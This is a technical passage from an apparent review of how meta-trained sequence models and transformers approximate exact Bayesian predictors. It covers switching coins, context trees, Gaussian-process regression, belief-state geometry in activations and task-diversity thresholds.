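With two tosses, the forecast of heads after one head is 0.625, halfway between 0.75, the KT forecast if the coin is the same, and 0.5, the forecast for a new coin. For 256 tosses, the prior covers about $2\times10^{45}$ arrangements of switches, but the recursion computes each half and quarter of the sequence only once. The extra computation per toss, compared with a single KT estimator, grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

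A second algorithm, LIN, also averages over all $2^{255}$ arrangements, but under its prior the probability of a switch is 1/2 after the first toss of a segment, 1/4 after the second and 1/6 after the third, so the longer a coin has been in use, the less likely it is to be switched after the next toss.

Genewein and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers, each from ten random starting points. They measured each network's regret on 10,000 new sequences, relative to a predictor that knows every switch and every bias. On data from PTW's prior, the best run of each architecture had nearly the same regret as PTW, though the plain recurrent network's was slightly higher. The LSTM matched PTW rather than LIN, which predicts these data well but not optimally. On data from LIN's prior, every network from every starting point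 matched LIN almost exactly.

The comparison also covered two other switching patterns. When the coin changed at fixed intervals, the networks learned the schedule and did as well as a KT estimator that restarts at each true switch. When segment lengths were drawn uniformly between 1 and 256, networks trained on that pattern had lower regret than LIN, the best algorithm in the study. How close they came to the Bayes mixture is unknown, because no exact algorithm was available to compute it.

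The networks also resembled the exact algorithms when the prior was wrong. PTW and the networks trained on its prior were both suboptimal on sequences with uniform segment lengths. The networks did slightly better than PTW, but architectures that had matched PTW more closely on data from PTW's prior tended to be less robust to the change. Networks trained on LIN's prior stayed close to LIN. We would not particularly expect a generally capable sequence predictor to share one algorithm's weaknesses, so this is good evidence that each network had learned its own training prior.

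Genewein and colleagues remark that a network could in theory beat PTW at some positions in the sequence, though not in total. That is true of individual sequences, but the network's average loss over the training distribution is at least as high as PTW's at every position.

### Sources with a variable memory

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) used binary sources in which the next bit depends on a varying number of recent bits, whereas tosses of a coin with a known bias are independent. For example, a source might use one coin after a 0, a second after 01 and a third after 11, so the second-to-last bit matters only when the last bit was 1. A binary tree describes such a source, with one coin at each leaf.

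The researchers generate each source by growing a tree from a single leaf. They split the leaf with probability 1/2 and repeat this for each new leaf, down to a maximum depth of 24. Each final leaf has a coin whose bias they draw from Beta(1/2, 1/2). The predictor does not receive the tree or the biases, and the number of possible trees has about three million digits.

Context Tree Weighting (CTW) averages over all of them exactly. For each possible recent history $s$, let $x^s$ be the bits that followed $s$ so far. CTW assigns them the probability

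$$P_s = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}(x^s) + \tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s},$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ extend the history by one earlier bit, and at the maximum depth $P_s$ is just $\mathrm{KT}(x^s)$. The value for the empty history is the probability of the whole sequence. PTW has the same recursion, except that it divides the sequence by position in time and CTW divides it by what came just before. Each new bit changes the counts for at most 25 histories, which is why the sum over so many trees is feasible.

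Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five architectures in three sizes on about 64 million sequences of 256 bits, with three random initializations for each. They tested the networks on 6,000 new sequences of the same length. Larger networks had lower regret in every architecture. The largest transformer, which had six layers, matched CTW's regret, and its forecasts almost completely overlap CTW's on the example sequence in the paper. The largest LSTM came close. Plain recurrent networks and recurrent networks with an external memory tape did worst.

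An average over these test sequences gives simple sources a lot of weight. The first split happens only half the time, so about half of the sequences come from a single ordinary coin. Similarly, half of the sequences from PTW's prior contain no switch. A network could therefore have a low average loss and still predict complicated sources badly. Grau-Moya and colleagues checked for this by separating the results by tree depth. Their networks did about equally well at all depths, but less well on contexts of intermediate length.

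The same study also tested networks on sequences generated by running random programs in a small programming language. The ideal predictor for this task is of the kind Solomonoff proposed and can't be computed, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss, calculated from the length of the program that produced each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than the bound. This shows that they found real patterns in the data, but the bound is loose, so a network could beat it and still be far from the ideal.

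### Structure shared between contexts

Each leaf of a context tree has its own coin bias, so the bits that follow one context carry no information about the bias in another. In an October 2026 study, Feder and Urbanke built sources whose contexts share structure. A predictor that uses this structure needs far fewer tokens to learn the rest of the source.

In one study, researchers specified a prior for each of six families of sources, computed the Bayes mixture, and trained transformers on sequences from the same prior. They then scored the mixture and the transformers on the same test sequences. The transformers ranged from two layers and about 117,000 parameters to eight layers and 26 million parameters. Every training update used 64 new sequences, each with newly drawn parameters, so the networks had no fixed list of tasks to memorize.

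For coin flips, the simplest family, Feder and Urbanke compared a two-layer network trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 with another trained on coins whose biases were drawn uniformly. They tested both on 4,096 sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first network's loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the exact Bayesian predictors for the same two priors is 2.290 bits, and both differences have a standard error of 0.015 bits.

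On sequences from its own prior, each network's total excess loss over its exact predictor across 256 predictions was 0.0017 bits for the two-coin prior and −0.0002 bits for the uniform prior. Both are close to zero given standard errors of about 0.0013. Using the wrong prior would have produced an excess loss roughly a thousand times larger, so this is a much sharper test than the two-toss example. The KL divergence averaged about 0.00001 bits per forecast for both networks, so by Pinsker's inequality their probabilities of heads were within about 0.002 of the exact ones in root mean square.

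In a harder family, each of 64 tokens represents a pair of numbers from 1 to 8. The two numbers follow independent Markov chains, so each number's next value depends only on its own current value. The mapping from pairs to tokens is the same in every sequence, but each sequence has new transition probabilities. A predictor that treated the 64 tokens as unrelated would have to estimate 64 × 63 = 4,032 free probabilities, while one that uses the pairs has to estimate only 2 × 8 × 7 = 112.

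The two-layer transformer matched the mixture closely but not exactly. On test sources with fixed settings for how strongly each chain favours a few successors, its loss exceeded the mixture's by up to 0.124 bits per token. This gap was largest after 32 tokens and fell to between 0.004 and 0.009 bits after 1,024. Four-layer networks trained on the same number of sequences reduced the largest gap to 0.044 and 0.049 bits in two runs.

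Feder and Urbanke hypothesize that the peak at intermediate lengths occurs because the right forecast is harder to learn there. Early in a sequence the posterior is still close to the prior, and late in the sequence it has nearly settled, so in both cases the right forecast is a fairly simple function of the counts. In between, it depends on the evidence in a more complicated way. This hypothesis would also fit the weakness that Grau-Moya and colleagues observed.

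On sequences from the full prior, the two-layer network's excess loss averaged 0.007 bits per token, which added up to 7.2 bits over 1,024 predictions. At that average loss, the root-mean-square difference between its forecasts and the exact ones is at most 0.05. In another family, the 64 tokens form a Markov chain whose rows of transition probabilities have almost nothing in common. The excess loss there totaled 31.7 bits, so the difference is at most 0.10.

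Feder and Urbanke also compared how much context the exact mixture and the two-layer transformer need to reach a given regret. They saved the exact forecasts before running the transformer. For each of three target levels of regret and four types of paired source, they recorded the first tested context length at which each predictor reached the target. The lengths were the same in six of the twelve comparisons. In the other six, the transformer reached the target at the next tested length, which was just under 20% longer. In one of these, the mixture reached a regret of 0.1 bits after 725 tokens and the transformer after 862.

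Both families have a structure that stays the same in every training sequence. When the code that maps pairs to tokens was hidden and changed with each sequence, two-layer networks performed much worse than the mixture. Closing most of the gap required larger networks and more training.

Feder and Urbanke also mixed three families in equal proportions without indicating to the predictor which one was in use. The first two are the paired source and the chain with nearly unrelated rows. In the third, a hidden ranking of tokens from common to rare, which they call a shared base, influences every row. The exact predictor computes a forecast under each family and averages the three, weighted by the families' posterior probabilities. Uncertainty about the family can add at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits to the loss over the whole sequence.

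After four tokens, the two-layer transformers' loss was about 0.02 bits per token higher than this mixture's, and the four-layer transformers' loss was 0.005 and 0.003 higher in the two runs. The gap differs between families, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the two-layer networks' total loss over four predictions minus the mixture's.

| Family that produced the sequence | Run 1 | Run 2 |
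| --- | --- | --- |
| Paired source | 0.023 bits | −0.018 bits |
| Shared base | 0.105 bits | 0.131 bits |
| Nearly unrelated rows | −0.027 bits | −0.005 bits |
| Average | 0.034 bits | 0.036 bits |

A negative value is possible for a single family because the mixture is optimal only for the three families together. The pattern would arise if the network gave the shared-base family too little weight, making it do worse on that family and sometimes slightly better on the others. Poor forecasts within the shared-base family could also produce the pattern, and the losses alone do not distinguish the two explanations.

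These results also do not show how a network reaches its forecasts, as Feder and Urbanke acknowledge: "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." A small excess loss does establish that the forecasts are right on most of the sequences that the training distribution produces.

### Regression and tables of data

The same training method works for datasets in which each example pairs an input $x$ with an output $y$. The context is a set of examples plus one new input, and the network predicts the missing output. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) describes this approach, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022 with transformers called prior-data fitted networks. The researcher defines the prior by writing a program that draws a random relationship between inputs and outputs, then draws a dataset from that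 relationship. The network trains on millions of these synthetic datasets, with log loss on the missing output.

The output is usually continuous, so the network predicts probabilities for bins, as in Agarwal and colleagues' regression test. Kang and colleagues prove that the best binned prediction gives each bin its probability under the exact posterior predictive, apart from a small correction for values outside the range. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to bin width.

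For an exact benchmark, they used Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, with a kernel $\kappa(x,x')$ that specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Suppose that the outputs also contain normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $Y$ be the list of observed outputs, $G$ the matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, and $k$ the list of kernel values between those inputs and the new one. The posterior predictive is then a normal distribution with

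$$\text{mean } k^\top (G+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}Y, \qquad \text{variance } \kappa(x,x)+\sigma^2-k^\top (G+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The variance is its value with no data minus an amount that depends on how informative the examples are about the new input. With $\kappa(x,x') = xx'$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give the same mean of 1 and variance of 1.5 as the earlier slope example.

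Kang and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 32 attention layers and 16 to 256 bins, and measured the total variation distance between their predictions and the exact predictive distribution. The tasks were linear regression with five inputs and 128 to 512 examples, and smooth nonlinear functions of two inputs with 64 to 128 examples. On both, the distance fell as they added layers and bins. They also prove that their version of the transformer has weights that approximate the exact distribution, with an error that falls exponentially in the number of layers until other errors dominate. The proof doesn't show that training finds those weights. In the experiments the error fell more slowly, more like a power of the depth, which could reflect imperfect training or averaging over datasets that differ in difficulty.

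According to Kang and colleagues, Müller and colleagues found that their networks' 95% prediction intervals were virtually indistinguishable from the exact ones on Gaussian processes. Matching the exact interval is a much harder test than containing the true output 95% of the time. A forecaster who ignored the examples and always gave the prior's 95% interval would also achieve that coverage, but the interval would be too wide. Kang and colleagues therefore report the width of their intervals together with the coverage.

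Another test used real house prices in Sacramento, where the network had to predict the price per square foot from a location. There is no true prior for house prices, so the network was compared with a Gaussian process whose hyperparameters had been fitted to the data. The two agreed closely in their means and in their 5% and 95% quantiles, except in areas with no nearby sales, where the context contains little evidence and the forecast depends mostly on the prior.

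In regression, the prior can also mix several families of functions, so the exact predictor must infer both the family and the function. According to Feder and Urbanke's summary, Panwar and colleagues found in 2024 that sufficiently capable transformers follow the exact Bayesian predictor on single families and on mixtures of them, but deviate from it on functions outside the training families.

The best-known application is TabPFN, a series of prior-data fitted networks for tables of data. Its designers train it on synthetic tables and then apply it to real ones without changing its weights. Version 2 has 12 attention layers, and its much more accurate successors, TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3 (2026), have 18 or 24. TabPFN's prior is too complicated for anyone to compute the exact posterior predictive, so its users judge it by its accuracy on real tables. High accuracy shows that the prior and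 the network together work well on such data, but not how closely the network matches the exact posterior predictive. A network that loosely approximates the posterior predictive under a good prior could outperform one that matches it exactly under a poor prior.

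## How a network with fixed weights carries out the update

A trained network's weights stay fixed, so in-context learning has to happen in the activations, the numbers the network computes from the tokens in its context. Different calculations can produce the same forecasts, so finding out which one the network uses requires looking inside it.

### The Bayesian predictor as a state machine

A predictor that follows Laplace's rule needs to store only two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. Each head adds one to $\alpha$, each tail adds one to $\beta$, and the predicted probability of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The same rules update the numbers and compute the prediction after every toss.

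Such a device is a state machine. Mikulik and colleagues write it as a pair of functions,

$$s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the latest observation, $s_t$ the new state and $y_t$ the forecast of what comes next. A recurrent network has exactly this form. Its weights determine $f$ and $g$, and its memory holds the state, so meta-training amounts to a search for good update rules.

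The state a predictor needs depends on the task. For the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the number of heads minus the number of tails is enough, which is why H and HHT lead to the same posterior. For normally distributed numbers with an unknown mean, the state is an estimate $m$ and its precision $p$ (the inverse of its variance). An observation $x$ whose noise has precision $\tau$ changes the estimate to $(pm+\tau x)/(p+\tau)$ and the precision to $p+\tau$, so each new observation gets less weight than the one before.

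### The simulation test

Mikulik and colleagues compared trained LSTMs with exact predictors by adapting the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some map $\phi$ assigns a state of $M$ to every state of $N$ so that matched states give the same outputs and stay matched when both machines receive the same inputs. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other.

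Suppose one machine counts heads and tails while another records the entire sequence of tosses. Both can make the same forecasts. The counting machine can simulate the recording machine, because every record has definite counts. The recording machine cannot simulate the counting machine, because HTH and THH put the counting machine in the same state, and $\phi$ would have to map that state to two different records.

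An LSTM's state in the prediction tasks is a list of 64 continuous values, so any match is approximate. The researchers reduced this list to its two or three main directions of variation, as many as the exact predictor's state has numbers. These directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained networks' states. A small neural network then learned $\phi$ from 500 episodes, and the researchers tested it on 500 others. They used two scores:

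- State dissimilarity is the mean squared error when $\phi$ predicts one machine's state from the other's.
- Output dissimilarity measures how much the forecast changes when the second machine computes it from the state that $\phi$ predicts. For prediction tasks, the measure is the KL divergence.

The exact predictor simulated the trained LSTMs well, with both scores close to zero. When the LSTMs simulated the exact predictor, the state scores were low in almost all cases, but the forecasts did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs store more than the counts and may have separate states for HTH and THH, since merging them would not reduce the training loss. The test may also contribute to the mismatch, because when it places a predicted state in the LSTM, it sets all the other directions of variation to their averages, and the forecast may depend on some of the variation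 this removes.

A more serious weakness of the state score is that untrained networks often do about as well on it as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to map each history to a different memory state. A flexible enough $\phi$ can then recover the counts from these states, even though the network has learned nothing about coins. The output score is more informative because an untrained network can't turn this information into the right forecast.

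Reinforcement learning provides clearer examples of agents that behave well without a minimal state. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to a wider set of tasks. In one task, the agent can give up some reward to listen for a tiger before choosing between two doors. Ordinary recurrent agents came close to the optimal return on most tasks, but their recurrent states remained far from the minimal Bayesian ones.

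Kuo and colleagues also built agents whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward, while the reward signal trained only the part that chooses actions. A narrow layer between the memory and that part came much closer to the Bayesian posterior. Letting the reward signal train the memory as well brought no further improvement. On most tasks, part of the benefit came from a penalty that keeps the narrow layer from storing unnecessary detail. Training a network to predict thus seems to push it towards Bayesian states more strongly than training it on reward does. But a network can behave optimally without reducing its history to a minimal sufficient statistic, and even in these agents the recurrent layer kept a redundant record.

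### Attention as a counter

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for every position in the context, rather than a single memory that it overwrites at each step. Each layer adds its results to these vectors. An attention head adds a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A feed-forward layer then transforms each position's vector separately.

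Feder and Urbanke write the exact forecast as $F(S(x_{<t}))$, where $S$ is a set of statistics of the context and $F$ turns them into probabilities. They propose that attention selects the relevant positions and accumulates the statistics, and that the feed-forward layers learn $F$.

For a coin, an attention head that weights every toss equally outputs the fraction of tosses that landed heads. The forecast also depends on the number of tosses. Under the uniform prior, it is 0.75 after two heads in two tosses and 0.9 after eight in eight, though the fraction is 1 in both cases. If the context begins with a fixed start token, that token's share of the attention shrinks as tosses accumulate, so the network can use this share to track the number of tosses. The feed-forward layers then have to learn to compute the forecast from the fraction and the share. A network trained on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins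 can use the same two numbers but must learn a different function because the prior is different.

When the next token depends on the current one, the predictor must count only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Suppose a Markov chain on the tokens A, B and C has produced ABACA, and the prior on each row of transition probabilities is uniform. So far, A has been followed once by B and once by C. The exact predictor adds one to each of the three counts, so it predicts B and C with probability 2/5 each and A with probability 1/5. Feder and Urbanke credit Edelman and colleagues with identifying attention heads, called statistical induction heads, that estimate such probabilities from the context.

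Some sources require more than a lookup. In Feder and Urbanke's shared-base family, the hidden ranking influences every row, so tokens that followed B or C help predict what follows A. The researchers tested forecasts at positions where the current token had just appeared for the first time, so a lookup finds nothing. After 64 tokens, in one setting of this family, the transformer's loss was 0.793 bits lower than a uniform forecast's, compared with 0.799 bits lower for the Bayes mixture. For a transformer trained on a family without a common ranking, the reduction was less than 0.0005 bits, as expected, because the other rows then provide no information about the new one.

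Inferring which family produced a sequence fits the same scheme. Each family's log-likelihood is a sum over positions, which attention can accumulate. Exponentiating and normalizing these sums gives the posterior weights. A hidden code is harder to infer. In the experiment where 16 labels stand for pairs of hidden values, the exact predictor averages over 259,459,200 possible codes, far too many for a network to list. Feder and Urbanke suggest that a transformer first forms counts, then compares them to work out which labels belong together, and then makes a forecast. This would explain why hidden codes require more layers.

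The account is plausible, and the test with new tokens shows that the transformers use evidence from other rows. But Feder and Urbanke present the mechanism as a hypothesis. They measured losses and did not check attention patterns or activations against the statistics.

Agarwal and colleagues found a related division inside small transformers. During training, attention patterns settled early, while the value vectors, which carry the information that attention passes along, came to encode the posterior more and more finely. According to the companion paper *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), a single direction explained 84% to 90% of the variation in these vectors. Position along it correlated strongly with the posterior's entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty ($|r| > 0.9$).

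That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining uncertainty in Agarwal and colleagues' task with random pairings of symbols depends only on how many pairs have appeared. A direction that only tracked position in the sequence would therefore correlate with it too. Another companion paper, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), found correlations of 0.65 to 0.80 with exact posteriors in large language models, but uncertainty usually falls as the context grows, so tracking position could produce these correlations too.

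### Posteriors in the residual stream

A stronger test is to check whether the activations contain the whole posterior. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, training each transformer on sequences from a single hidden Markov model. The posterior, called the belief state, is therefore over that model's current hidden state rather than over tasks. The update is still Bayes' rule, with an extra step because the hidden state can change between tokens.

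The main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, and each state favours a different token. Suppose that at each step the state either stays the same with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.15, then emits its favoured token with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. Starting from equal probabilities, seeing token A raises the posterior on A's state from 1/3 to 0.6. Because the state may change before the next token, this probability falls to 0.48, and a second A raises it to 0.735. Unlike with coin flips, the order of the tokens matters, and the posterior on A's state is 0.316 after AB but 0.513 after BA.

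A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that an observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing of activations and beliefs, the mapped activations collapsed to a point, so a linear map could not produce the fractal from just any set of activations.

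For Mess3, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so a network that represented only those probabilities would give a similar result. In a second process, different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. This process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. After the first bit of a group, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but a predictor still has to remember the first bit because the third depends on it.

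In the transformer trained on this process, distances between activations matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) but distances between next-token forecasts poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The full belief could be read only from all the layers together. This makes sense because the last layer only has to produce the current forecast, and later positions can get the rest of the belief from earlier layers. Shai and colleagues also note that an earlier, hand-built transformer solves this task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. Training therefore tends to produce linear representations even though optimal prediction does not require them.

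### Adding evidence in parallel

Bayes' rule for a hidden Markov model is recursive, since each belief depends on the one before, whereas an attention layer processes all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this. They found that attention computes a simpler quantity, which starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each token:

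$$\Pr(S_t) + \sum_{s \le t}\bigl[\Pr(S_t \mid x_s) - \Pr(S_t)\bigr].$$

Here $S_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$. Each correction is the change in belief that one token would justify on its own. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since. If the state moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, the correction from a token $n$ steps back is multiplied by $(1-3x)^n$, which is $0.55^n$ in the example above.

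| Tokens so far | Exact posterior on A's state | Prior plus separate corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| AB | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| AA | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| AAAAAAAA | 0.818 | 0.921 |

The sum is a good approximation for short contexts, but it overshoots when several tokens shift the beliefs in the same direction, because each correction is computed separately. The feed-forward layer compensates for this overshoot. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the fractal in the residual stream after attention closely resembled the one predicted from separate corrections. After the feed-forward layer, the fractal was different and matched the exact beliefs. The learned attention weights also decayed with distance at the predicted rate.

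The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when $x$ is above 1/3. The factor $1-3x$ is then negative, so a token's influence changes sign with each step, but attention weights cannot be negative. One-head transformers performed worse on such data, while two heads that pushed in opposite directions reproduced the alternating pattern.

This is the most complete account so far of how a trained transformer computes a posterior. It also connects with counting, because if the hidden state never changed, attention would not decay and would weigh all tokens equally, as for a coin. However, the experiments used only one layer and one family of processes, and the match was best when each state favoured its own token only moderately or not at all. Why the feed-forward layer learns this particular correction remains unexplained.

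### Does the network use the posterior it contains?

A network may not use a posterior in its forecast even if researchers can decode that posterior from its activations, as the untrained LSTMs show. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether their networks used it. The usual test is to change the activations so that they encode a different belief and see whether the forecast changes as Bayes' rule requires.

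Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network. They compared three ways of finding the directions that encode the belief. Ordinary regression chooses the directions that decode the belief most accurately. Ridge regression does the same but penalizes large weights. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead chooses directions by how changing the network's activations along them affects the output. The table shows mean squared errors, with the steering error measured against the forecast that the new belief implies.

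| Method | Error in decoding the belief | Error after steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The most accurate decoder was useless for steering. Emneby and colleagues trace this to how regression weights each principal direction of the activations. The weight is the direction's covariance with the belief divided by its variance, so a direction that barely varies can receive a huge weight from a tiny covariance, even if the network does not use it. Ridge regression removes this effect by adding a penalty to the divisor. The researchers chose the size of the penalty to minimize steering error, so the ridge result is not independent evidence, but the DAS result shows that suitable directions exist.

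These interventions took place after the network's last layer, where only the conversion to probabilities remains. They show that the forecast depends on the encoded belief in the right way, but not that the network uses this belief to compute the next belief.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, studied transformers that predict two simulated agents reacting to each other. The exact belief about the pair splits into a separate belief about each agent. With three memory states per agent and three possible actions, this reduces the numbers needed from up to 26 to 10. The transformers learned the separate form. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence, the forecast moved about 98% of the way to the Bayesian forecast for the new combination. Partial replacements gave intermediate forecasts, so the network had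 not just memorized a response to each belief. The method did not work for every process they tried.

Results for pretrained language models conflict. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that open models given data from a hidden Markov model come to represent its belief states, and that the directions representing them affect the models' predictions. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that the belief was easy to decode from one such model, OLMo-2-1B, but that intervening did not affect its predictions in this way, even when the intervention replaced the full residual stream. Decoding accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model uses the belief to make predictions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes requiring any claimed internal state to pass an intervention test, with an untrained transformer for comparison.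 *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Effiezal Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) infers a network's beliefs from the continuations it generates, without using activations.

### Gradient descent as a possible implementation

In another account of in-context learning, a transformer's layers carry out gradient descent on the examples in the context. They update an estimate stored in the activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. This need not conflict with the Bayesian account, since gradient descent can compute the posterior predictive.

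Take the earlier regression example, where the slope had a normal prior and the only observation was $x = 1$, $y = 2$. The posterior mean of the slope is the value of $b$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac12(2-b)^2 + \tfrac12 b^2.$$

At $b = 0$, the gradient is $-2$, so one step of size 1/2 moves $b$ to 1, exactly the posterior mean. With more examples, $b$ approaches the posterior mean over repeated steps of a suitable size. The first step from zero is proportional to the sum of $x_i y_i$ over the examples, the kind of sum attention can compute. In this task, a network that runs gradient descent and one that applies the Bayesian formula directly can give the same outputs.

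The two accounts' predictions differ when the prior is not normal. Suppose the slope is either $-1$ or 1, with equal probability, and the observation is $x = 1$, $y = 4$. The slope cannot exceed 1, and its posterior mean is 0.999, but gradient descent on the same kind of objective converges to 2. A network trained on this prior therefore has to compute its prediction another way to minimize its loss.

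A transformer could also run statistical procedures other than gradient descent. Feder and Urbanke describe a 2023 construction by Bai and colleagues in which a transformer runs several procedures on the context and selects one by checking how well each performs on part of the data. The Bayes mixture instead averages over the candidates, so its forecasts differ from those of the construction when the evidence leaves more than one candidate plausible.

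## Which prior the network learns when training tasks are few

Each of Feder and Urbanke's coin networks learned the prior that generated its training data, whether that prior allowed only two biases or supplied a new one for every sequence. Many training sets fall between these extremes, with a limited number of tasks from a wider distribution and many sequences for each task.

Suppose an experimenter draws $M$ biases uniformly between 0 and 1, makes a coin for each, and puts the coins in a bag. Each training sequence consists of new tosses of a coin picked at random from the bag, so the same coins recur during training. The prior in the theorem is now the distribution that gives each of these $M$ biases equal probability. Someone who instead used the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 as the prior would forecast worse for these coins but better on average for new ones.

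The *memorizing predictor* is the Bayesian predictor whose prior is the $M$ training tasks. The *generalizing predictor* has as its prior the wider distribution that the tasks came from. The number $M$ is the *task diversity*. For any finite $M$, the memorizing predictor has the lowest expected loss on the training distribution, so by the theorem an ideally trained network would match it, but real networks do so only when $M$ is small enough.

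### The two predictors for linear regression

Most of the evidence comes from linear regression, where both predictors have simple formulas. A task is a vector $w$ of $D$ weights. Each example pairs an input $x$, a vector of $D$ random numbers, with an output $y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The network receives some examples and a new input, and predicts that input's output. Training minimizes squared error, so the best prediction is the posterior mean of the output. This mean equals $\hat w^\top x$, where $\hat w$ is the posterior mean of the weights, because the noise averages to zero.

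If the prior is a list of $M$ equally likely vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$, the posterior mean after $k$ examples is

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j)^2\bigr)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (y_j - w^{(l)\top}x_j)^2\bigr)}.$$

The memorizing predictor's estimate can only be an average of the vectors $w^{(i)}$ on the list, weighted by their posterior weights $\pi_i$. The weight $\pi_i$ is large if $w^{(i)}$ fits the examples well.

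For the generalizing predictor, the prior on each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $X$ be the matrix with one example's input in each row, and $Y$ the list of outputs. The posterior mean is then

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

which statisticians call ridge regression. It is ordinary least squares with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, and it makes no reference to the training tasks.

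A case with one weight shows how much the memorizing estimate and ridge regression can differ. Suppose the list holds the slopes 1.5 and −0.5, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context holds one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The posterior weight on the slope 1.5 is 0.98, so the memorizing estimate is 1.46, while ridge regression gives 0.8. If the true slope is 1, the ridge estimate converges to 1 as examples are added, while the memorizing estimate converges to 1.5, the closest slope on the list.

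### A threshold in task diversity

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested which predictor a transformer learns. They drew $M$ eight-dimensional weight vectors from the normal prior and kept this list fixed during training. Each training sequence contained 16 examples generated from one vector in the list, with new inputs and new noise. Their main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences (500,000 batches of 256). They then measured its error on new data from the training tasks and on new tasks drawn from the normal prior.

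When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the memorizing predictor. It was close to optimal on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, it behaved less like the memorizing predictor and more like ridge regression. This raised its error on the training distribution above the minimum but made it far better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks.

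To test whether a network that stops short of the optimum just needs more training, Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the batch size, which gave the network more sequences from each task without adding any tasks. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), this moved the network towards the memorizing predictor, as one would expect for any value of $M$. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

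At the threshold, the memorizing predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the result can't be explained by the two predictors becoming more alike as the list grows. They become more alike because a long enough list covers the space of tasks, but 32,768 vectors cover an eight-dimensional space only thinly. A grid with only four values for each weight would need 65,536.

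The network also doesn't seem to be a smoothed version of the memorizing predictor. Raventós and colleagues built one by replacing each vector on the list with a small normal distribution around it, using the width that worked best on new tasks, and the network still beat it. They also tested the network on tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 32 training tasks, it did as badly as the memorizing predictor, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression.

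The threshold depends on the network. For a smaller network with four layers, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network wider or deeper raised it. Penalizing large network weights lowered the threshold in the main network but also reduced its accuracy. The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the number of regression weights, from about $2^{14}$ tasks for 8 weights to $2^{15}$ for 16 and $2^{16}$ for 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of weights.

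### Is ridge regression non-Bayesian here?

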